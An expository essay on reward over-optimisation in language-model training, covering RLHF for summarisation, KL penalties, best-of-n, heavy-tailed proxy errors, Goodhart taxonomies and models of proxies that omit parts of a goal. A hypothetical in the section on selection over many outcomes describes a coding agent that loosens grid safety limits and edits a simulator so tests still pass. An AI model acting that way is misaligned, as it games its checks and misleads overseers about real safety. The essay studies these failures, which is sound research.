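# Reward over-optimisation and the specification of vague goals

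## Goals, proxies and what makes a goal vague

Reward over-optimisation is a failure of systems that learn by raising a score. The score is a proxy for something people want. Up to a point, a higher score brings them more of it, but past that point they get less even as the score keeps rising. Developers of language models often run into this because training requires a numerical score, and much of what users want from an assistant, such as help, tact and a sensible length, has no exact formula. Many of these goals are also vague. For example, nobody can point to the word at which a summary stops being "reasonably short". A developer who turns such a goal into a score has to decide how to treat borderline cases.

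### A request for a summary

Suppose someone gives an assistant a long article and asks for "a reasonably short, faithful summary". The true goal is what this person wants, whether or not anyone could write it down exactly. The developer cannot train on that goal directly, so they pick a proxy, a specified or learned objective that training optimises instead. A crude proxy might count the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. A better one draws on people's judgements of which summaries are good.

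Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built something very close to this assistant. It condensed Reddit posts into summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a loop that starts from a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Such a model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before it is optimised against the proxy.

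The researchers sampled pairs of summaries and paid labellers to pick the better one of each pair, which gave them about 65,000 comparisons. On these they trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each summary a single number, its reward. For each comparison the training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of zero amounts to predicting a coin flip. A gap of 1 predicts that the labeller will pick the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only gaps matter here, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

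In the last step, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Researchers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's output and repeat the process. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation.

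"Reasonably short" fared less well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers tended to favour longer summaries, and that the models drifted to the longest length the rules allowed. The reward model exaggerated the labellers' preference by a small amount, which optimisation can increase. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges chose the shorter version about three times in four, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about two times in three.

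### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare how strongly policies have been optimised, researchers measure how much each has changed from a reference policy, usually with KL divergence. For each response the optimised policy produces, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, then average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that the policy has not changed.

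*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example in which a model produces either a good or a poor summary, each with probability ½. If we draw two summaries and keep the better one, the result is poor only if both draws were poor, so the probabilities become ¾ for good and ¼ for poor. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is ¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½), or about 0.13 nats.

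Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, so drawing two and keeping the better is the case n = 2. It needs no further training, and raising n makes the optimisation stronger. Stiennon and colleagues calculated its KL divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.2 nats for best-of-8. Beirami and colleagues proved that this widely used formula is only an upper bound. In the two-summary example, the formula grows without limit as n rises, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. For ordinary text, where a model rarely writes the same response twice, the formula is close to exact at moderate n.

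KL divergence can also act as a brake. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

total reward = r(response) − λ log(probability now ÷ probability under the reference policy).

A larger λ means weaker optimisation. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores for very different summaries are unreliable.

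### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that monetary statistics lost their usual relation to the economy once central banks tried to use them to guide policy. The law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits that sentence to Strathern in 1997, while Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces it to a 1996 essay by Hoskin.

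The popular wording of Goodhart's law does not distinguish between two ways a measure can stop being good. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Over-optimisation is the harmful case, in which raising the proxy further lowers attainment of the true goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word in the same sense for learned reward models, where attainment of the true goal typically rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues.

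Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation when they trained policies against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but became much worse with heavy optimisation, and at the heavy end higher reward went with lower human preference. In an example from OpenAI's account, a 28-year-old man had asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and the over-optimised summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

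Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised policy has become better at what the proxy rewards, and its scores may hold up on posts it has never seen. Testing on new posts with the same reward model will not reveal the fault, because the proxy was never quite the right target.

### Borderline cases

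Everything so far also applies to precise goals. "Win at chess" is precise, but a poor proxy for it, such as the number of pieces captured, could still mislead. The word "reasonably" adds a separate difficulty because it is vague.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, which no further inquiry could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Measuring him again would not help. "Short" is also vague when applied to a summary of a long article. A 60-word summary is clearly short and a 3,000-word one clearly is not. But a person might know that a summary has exactly 140 words, and know the article and the reader's purpose, and still be unable to say whether the summary is short.

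Vague terms also give rise to an old puzzle, the sorites (from the Greek for "heap"):

1. A summary of 100 words is short enough.
2. If a summary of some length is short enough, so is one that is a single word longer.
3. So a summary of 10,000 words is short enough.

The conclusion is absurd, but each step looks harmless. If 100 words is short enough, surely 101 is too. In standard logic, anyone who rejects the second premise must accept that some exact number of words is short enough while one more is not. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, accept this and hold that the boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Most philosophers find that hard to believe. On either view, a developer can't find the number by collecting more data.

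Other problems look like vagueness but call for different treatment. Sometimes there is an exact requirement that the assistant does not know. If the summary has to go into a web form that cuts off everything after 120 words, the user only needs to mention the limit. Sometimes a word has two meanings. "Faithful" could mean that the summary adds nothing to the article's facts, or that it keeps the article's tone, and the user can settle the matter by saying which. A speaker cannot resolve vagueness this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Similarly, a user who says that "reasonably short" means "at most 120 words" has replaced the original request with a more precise one. That may be sensible, but the choice of 120 still needs a justification.

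Finally, a request may leave something out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. His wish was clear but lacked exceptions. The paper argues that a foolproof list of exceptions might have to name an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. Similarly, a user who wants a summary may not think to ask that it leave out a private telephone number. That requirement is precise, and adding it to the request would fix the omission. Adding a requirement of this kind would not resolve the case of the 140-word summary, so if training needs a reward for that summary, somebody has to make one up.

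Disagreement between judges is an unreliable sign that a goal is vague. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another on 73% of one set of comparisons, and on about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. These percentages fit two explanations. Discussion may have exposed details that someone had missed, in which case much of the original disagreement was error. Or the researchers may have settled on a convention for cases that had no right answer.

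### Degrees are not the same as vagueness

One way to specify a goal that has no clear boundary is to score outcomes on a scale instead of passing or failing them. A threshold is a sharp cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. It might give full marks up to 120 words and none beyond that. A graded specification lets outcomes satisfy the goal to a degree. It might give full marks up to 100 words, then reduce them steadily to zero at 200.

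The second rule seems closer to what "reasonably short" means, but it is just as precise as the first, since it gives a 140-word summary a score of exactly 0.6. Lanius (2021) makes the underlying point in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?* with a story from the linguist Kees van Deemter. One of an emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and the only witness reports that the thief was "tall". The emperor saves time by searching the tallest first. Lanius argues that he benefits from the fact that height comes in degrees, not from the vagueness of "tall", because a term with a cut-off at precisely 170 centimetres would let him rank the suspects just as well.

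A graded specification therefore makes the score precise but leaves the goal vague. It also needs endpoints, and choosing 100 and 200 rather than 90 and 250 is as arbitrary as choosing a single cut-off, because borderline regions usually have no clear beginning or end. The graded version may still be the better proxy, but that depends on what an optimiser does with it.

### Where softness can enter

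Softness can enter well before anyone writes a reward, through the judgements that developers collect. A labeller may pick the better of two summaries, rate each one, or mark how much better one is. Stiennon's labellers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss given above uses only which summary won. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains this way, reducing graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected".

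Besides a cut-off or a ramp, a developer can choose a saturating reward, which rises with quality but flattens towards an upper bound, so that turning a very good summary into a superb one adds little reward.

Most goals also have several parts, which can be combined strictly or leniently. Stiennon's guide for labellers listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with the warning that "none of these dimensions are simple yes/no matters". It gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. On a post about anxiety over wedding dresses, four labellers chose a summary that was slightly inaccurate and three chose one that was accurate but missed the essence. A developer could add up weighted scores for accuracy and coverage, or insist on a minimum for each. Writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model uses to score a response, requires the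 developer to make that choice explicit.

The remaining place for softness is the optimiser, which is soft if it stops short of the proxy's maximum. Best-of-n with a small n and training with a large λ are both soft in this sense. A soft goal does not make the optimiser soft. The Alignment Forum entry *soft optimizer* describes a machine that earns 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The goal looks modest because a second pink car earns nothing extra, but a strong optimiser will still go to extremes. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with 0.999. Similarly, an assistant that earns full marks for any summary its judge accepts as faithful might copy whole sentences from the article to make acceptance slightly more certain, even if the summary becomes less readable.

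A soft optimiser can also pursue a goal with a sharp boundary. But a weaker search also misses real improvements, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that uniformly weaker optimisation will be cost-effective. Grading the goal seems to lose fewer improvements, but a graded score is still a proxy, and a strong optimiser can exploit any errors in it. Which of these kinds of softness reduces over-optimisation, and how?

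## When selecting on a noisy proxy helps and when it harms

How much harm optimisation does depends first on the errors in the proxy. A simple way to study them is to treat the score of each response as a sum,

score = X + Z,

where X is the response's true value and Z is the proxy's error. Suppose an assistant drafts thousands of summaries and we keep only those that score above some cut-off. Some of them are good, and others got through because the reward model overrated them. Raising the cut-off always raises the average score of the summaries we keep. Whether it also raises their average true value depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether they occur more among good summaries or bad ones.

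### Normal errors

Suppose first that X and Z each follow a normal distribution and are independent, so that a summary's true value tells us nothing about its error. For normal variables, the best prediction of X from the score is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of X with the score, divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is just Var(X), since an independent error adds nothing to it, and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). At a score of c, the expected true value is therefore

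E[X | score = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the true value and the error both average zero and have equal variances, the last factor is ½, and a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the same score predicts only 1.

Anyone who took the 4 at face value will be disappointed. But the factor is always positive, so a higher score always predicts a higher true value, and the top-scoring summary still has the highest expected true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Applying the discount corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the same summary is chosen. Gao and colleagues point out that this mechanism alone can't make the true value rise and then fall. They observed that pattern, so some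 other mechanism must also have been involved in their experiments.

The score becomes less informative among the summaries that pass a strict cut-off, but with normally distributed errors this happens very slowly. By a rule of thumb from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a proxy whose overall correlation with the true value is 0.99 remains useful until we keep fewer than about one candidate in 50 billion.

### Heavy-tailed errors

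That reassurance depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never happen. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

Suppose true values are still normal but large errors follow a power law, with a density proportional to 1/z⁴, and compare a summary of true value 2 with one of true value 0. To reach a score of 10, the better summary needs an error of 8 and the worse one an error of 10. The smaller error is (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as likely, so a score of 10 is decent evidence of quality. To reach a score of 100, they need errors of 98 and 100, and the smaller one is only 1.08 times as likely. A score of 100 is therefore almost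 no evidence of which summary we have. With normal errors of variance 1, the ratio is already about 66 million at a score of 10, and it grows as the score rises.

The expected true value can therefore rise and then fall as the score increases. At moderate scores, most errors are small and a better score usually means a better summary. Once the score is higher than true value could plausibly explain, the excess has to come from error, and the summaries we keep look more and more like an unselected sample.

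Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both sides of this contrast. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its average before selection as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. They also show that a KL penalty does not always prevent the first outcome. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for that outcome, because the optimiser ends up no worse than if it had done nothing. This follows from independence. A better summary needs less help from the error to clear any cut-off, so good summaries are never rarer among those selected than they were at the start.

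The effect of selection depends on how the tails of X and Z compare. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, then by symmetry each accounts for half of the score on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied power laws for both and found that the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top if the error has the thinner tail, but misleading if it has the thicker one. In one of their examples, the problem appeared only when selection kept about one candidate in four million, so a test on a few thousand would have missed it. But they warn that with heavy-tailed errors, keeping fewer than about 14% of candidates may already be counterproductive, even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

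To find out whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and a deliberate search for high-scoring token strings raised the reward only from 0.33 to 2.24. This evidence is indirect because they could observe only the total score, not the error, and they expect that errors in practice are not independent of true value.

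El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more worried about systems that change the people they serve. They simulated a recommender whose proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The proxy differed from true satisfaction only in underestimating how strongly past recommendations shift the user's tastes. Of 100,000 candidate settings, the one with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539.

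### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang formally define when a proxy becomes useless or harmful, using the correlation between score and true value among the candidates that survive selection. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, and strong if it becomes negative.

In one example of the weak form, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. Once the cut-off is above 1, every summary needs some error to pass. Because the error is exponential, raising the cut-off further removes the same proportion of the remaining summaries at every true value. The average true value therefore levels off at about 0.9, and further optimisation wastes effort but does no damage.

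If we replace the exponential error with a power-law one, we get the strong form. The average true value rises at first, then falls back towards the 0.5 it had without selection. During the decline, the best-scoring survivors tend to be the worse summaries. A poor summary needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. With the 1/z⁴ density and a cut-off of 10, survivors with a true value of 0 score 15 on average, while those with a true value of 1 score 14.5.

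All of these examples assume that the error is independent of the true value. That is hard to believe of a reward model, whose scores are less reliable for summaries unlike those in its training data. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and define the forms mainly by what happens to the true value:

- Under the benign form, the correlation among survivors approaches zero, but the expected true value still climbs to its maximum.
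- Under the weak form, the expected true value stays below some limit short of the maximum.
- Under the strong form, the expected true value goes to its minimum.

They add a fourth case, "no Goodhart", in which the score stays informative and the true value reaches its maximum.

In their benign example, the true values and errors are both normally distributed and may be correlated. Suppose the true values have variance 2 and the errors have variance 1. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected summaries approaches 67% of the cut-off if the two are independent, 63% if their covariance is 0.5, and 75% if it is −0.5. The figure is highest with negative covariance because the proxy then tends to underrate good summaries, so a summary that still scores very high must be very good.

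In the example of the strong form, the error depends on the true value, and the worst candidates have the largest errors. Selecting on the score therefore favours the worst candidates, and the expected true value goes to zero, the minimum in this example. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The rule that heavier tails are worse therefore holds for independent errors but not in general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a more extreme case, in which the true value falls without limit even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value.

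The two papers use the same words differently, as the table shows.

| True value | Error | Average true value under ever stricter selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to its starting average | Strong | Weak |
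| Exponential | Power law, largest for low true values | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

When errors depend on true value, selection can do harm even without a heavy tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true value of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its proxy score to 0.64, just above the best output's 0.62. Without selection, the average true value is 0.743. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84 because the sample usually includes the best output and rarely includes the third. Best-of-50 draws the third output about 64% of the time and always selects it when drawn, so the average falls to 0.58, and it approaches 0.4 as n grows.

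### Four mechanisms

A proxy can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how its errors are distributed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Garrabrant had earlier illustrated them in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using the link between height and basketball ability.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its noise, as in the normal case above. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
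- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, its usual relation to the goal breaks down, as with the rare third output. The tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Practising basketball won't make anyone taller, and padding an answer won't improve it, even if good answers tend to be long.
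- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. Aspiring players might lie about their height.

Independent heavy-tailed error fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is regressional by definition, because the proxy's only flaw is noise, but the true value can still fall. Gao and colleagues' claim that regressional effects never cause a reversal applies only to errors that are normal or confined to a small range. They attribute the reversal in their own experiments mainly to the extremal mechanism. They did not expect the adversarial mechanism, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

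The remedy depends on the mechanism. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a proxy more closely correlated with the goal for regressional problems. For extremal problems, it suggests choosing a high-scoring option, but not one that scores so high that it lies far outside the conditions in which people learned to trust the proxy.

### Selection over very many outcomes

Extremal failures become harder to rule out as the number of reachable outcomes grows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who has a true reward for every outcome but can pass on only a proxy. A capable agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns,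 so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so the tests still pass.

Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of acting without any knowledge, as when a robot with random controls falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the value of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to the true one. In the model, this is assumed to be much worse, because a competent agent can bring about outcomes that look nothing like the present world.

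Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. We divide by p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one in a million is attainable, the proxy needs a long list of safe alternatives.

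The bound depends heavily on the numbers we assume. In the simplest version of the model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the safety threshold is 0.5, and one outcome in a million is attainable. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, some sixty times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected. A large company could collect that many. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

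The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. An extension allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes, but none between clusters. The designer must also fix the proxy before the agent starts, so the result does not cover an agent that keeps asking for feedback. It is best read as a warning about specifying a goal only once in an unfamiliar setting.

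A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than acting without knowledge, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem shows only that such a combination exists. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) builds on this approach with separate budgets for how far the policy moves and how much preference data the proxy was trained on.

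### When the error has no exact size

Every result so far assumes that each outcome has an exact true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang remark that our preferences are usually too vague to formalise, but their model still gives each candidate a precise true score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the assumption explicit by supposing that people could in principle write down their preferences exactly, given enough time. But no amount of time would settle a borderline case such as the 140-word summary.

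The error is the score minus the true value, so if the true value is not fully defined, neither is the error. Suppose a request has two reasonable interpretations, and true value accounts for half of the variance in scores under the first and a quarter under the second. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2 under the first interpretation and 1 under the second. Bayes' rule can't determine how much to discount the score, because the request does not settle which interpretation is right.

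The tail of the error distribution is no better defined. Suppose the reward model slightly favours length and the policy drifts towards enormous summaries. "Reasonably short" doesn't specify whether a 10,000-word summary is twice as bad as a 1,000-word one or a hundred times as bad, so the size of the reward model's error on the longer summary depends on what we decide. Whether errors count as heavy-tailed may therefore depend partly on a scale that nobody has chosen.

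On any sensible reading, 10,000 words is not "reasonably short", so a policy whose outputs have grown to that length in pursuit of reward has been optimised too far. But the point at which the decline began can depend on whether the limit is set at 120 words or 200. Within that range, there may be no fact about exactly how much optimisation would have been best.

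## What happens to the parts of a goal that the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no noise can still mislead if it measures one part of the goal perfectly and ignores another. Suppose a developer rewards summaries only for the number of facts they contain. Even if every count is accurate, the summaries could become unreadable, because words used to add facts are not available to explain how the facts fit together.

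Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of this problem. They describe the state of the world as a list of numbers called features. True utility measures how well the true goal is met, and it rises with every feature. The proxy covers only some of the features and rises with each of those. Raising any feature takes more resources, and total resource use can't exceed a limit. Each feature also has a minimum value. An optimiser changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

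One example is a system that ranks posts for users. Four features matter: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four features. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement as the proxy.

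Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and every floor is zero. True utility is then 16. Moving resources towards the proxy at first raises true utility, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four features are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. True utility is then also 14.1, lower than at the start. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell. This happened whichever features they put into the proxy.

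### Why the omitted features fall to their floors

Suppose the optimiser has finished, and diversity, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor.

1. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy stays the same because it does not depend on diversity.
2. Less diversity costs less, so part of the budget is now free.
3. Spend that part on revenue. The proxy rises.

The proxy was therefore not at its maximum. The same argument applies to each omitted feature, so if the optimiser settles at the proxy's maximum, all the omitted features must be at their lowest possible values.

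This argument does not depend on true utility. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the result therefore also applies to a proxy that measures nothing people want but has tended to rise and fall with something they do want. If the two compete for resources, maximising the proxy reduces the thing people want to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions about rising costs and a rising proxy, and one of the paper's reviewers at the NeurIPS conference complained that a casual reader might miss this. Real features don't always compete. Careful reasoning can make a summary both more accurate and more coherent, so optimising a proxy for accuracy alone may also improve coherence.

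In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder result with a model that economists developed for employees whose employers can measure only some of their tasks. The agent's behaviour depends partly on its score and partly on the true goal, and effort on each feature has diminishing returns. Suppose two features matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the score covers only the first feature, at its true weight. An equal split of effort would be best for the true goal. The omitted feature gets 20% of the effort if the score and the true goal have equal influence, and 1% if the score has 90% of the influence. It gets no effort only in special cases, such as when the first bit of effort on it brings too little return.

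Wang and Huang also argue that omissions multiply as developers give an assistant more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If many pairs can go wrong in their own way, and testing grows only in proportion to the number of tools, developers will check a shrinking share of what matters. But Wang and Huang count features without weighing their importance, and most pairs of tools may hardly matter.

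### When the outcome is worse than the start

An omitted feature at its floor isn't always a disaster. Neth's example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty, with floors at zero. True utility is x + y, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so it is best to split the budget evenly. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the optimiser lowers y to zero. That leaves 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

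The table follows one possible route from a start at (3, 3), where part of the budget is still unspent.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step uses up the spare budget and only helps. After that, every gain in x reduces y, and the trade-off gets steadily worse. But if the starting point is (2, 2), where true utility is 4, the same end point is a small improvement.

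Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed compactness as a condition that would guarantee harm. For every level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and fit the budget, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, if we keep moving in any one direction, we eventually either exceed the budget or fall below that level. Their theorem states that compactness holds if and only if, for every proxy that omits something, optimising the proxy brings true utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

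Neth's example satisfies compactness. If y could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the optimiser would take it there to raise x by another 0.07, and true utility would drop to about −5.7.

Compactness does not guarantee that optimising the proxy will reduce true utility, because trading the omitted attribute for the one the proxy measures may never become harmful. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y loses one unit of true utility and gains two, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum together.

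Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of over-optimisation. The first is that it is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. The start at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, yet optimising the proxy improves on it. The second is that it is too strong, because it excludes every true utility that has a lower limit. If true utility can't fall below −100, for example, the set of states with utility of at least −100 includes every state, however far some feature has fallen, so the set is unbounded.

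To show that a lower limit on true utility offers no protection, Neth passes x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The best state now has a true utility of 0.9987, the start at (3, 3) has 0.9975, and the state that maximises the proxy has 0.986. The loss is small only because utility has been rescaled. The optimiser still ends at (4.25, 0), which is still worse than the start. Marklund and colleagues likewise assume a true reward between −1 and 1 in their theorem about catastrophe. Applying a sigmoid to the proxy would not help against an optimiser that finds the proxy's exact maximum, because a sigmoid always rises and so leaves that maximum at x = 4.25.

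### An argument that needs only an ordering

In place of compactness, Neth suggests two conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state where true utility is highest, some omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: at the start, some omitted feature is above its floor, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the start.

Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest value, so Minimal Balance implies that the result falls short of the best attainable state. Actual Balance is a stronger condition, which implies that the result is worse than doing nothing. In the example, no state with y = 0 has a true utility above 4.25. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the true utility is higher than that, and fails at (2, 2), where it is not. In both cases, this correctly indicates whether maximising the proxy is worse than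 doing nothing.

Neth argues for Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them. But if its papers have some significance now, no number of worthless ones would make up for losing it. The condition is less convincing when the proxy omits only something trivial, such as a summary's use of semicolons, because nobody would mind much if that fell to its minimum.

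Minimal Balance and Actual Balance also require much less precision about the true goal than Compactness does. Compactness depends on differences in utility, so it requires a numerical scale on which only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Actual Balance requires an ordering of states from worse to better, but Neth notes that the ordering may leave some pairs of states unranked.

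Actual Balance doesn't depend on a choice of scale, which matters when the goal is vague. With noisy proxies, both the size of an error and the shape of its distribution could depend on a scale that nobody had chosen. A user may be unable to say whether a 140-word summary is better than a 120-word one that leaves out a detail, but the argument requires only that the current summaries are better than any summary whose readability has fallen to its minimum. If that holds on every reasonable reading of the request, then a proxy that omits readability will eventually make the summaries worse on every reasonable reading too.

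The model still treats each feature as an exact number with an exact floor, even though "readable" is about as vague as "short". An ordering also doesn't measure how much harm the proxy does. Neth defines two losses, which measure how far the state that maximises the proxy falls below the best attainable state and below the starting state. In the example, the first loss is about 2.4. The second is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative sign means a gain. To decide whether measuring beauty is worth paying for, a developer has to compare the price with the first loss, which requires a numerical scale.

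The conditions also don't determine when true utility starts to fall, which may be at the first step or only near the end. Neth concludes that decision procedures such as cost-benefit analysis, which maximise measurable proxies for what matters, are often self-defeating in the long run. That conclusion applies only to people who keep pushing a fixed measure towards its limit, and a government that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges is far from that limit.

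### How rarely two rewards are safe to swap

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigated how often a proxy can leave things out and still be safe however far an optimiser pushes it. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the first reward and lower the second. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A tie doesn't make a pair hackable, so one reward may treat two policies as equal while the other ranks one above the other.

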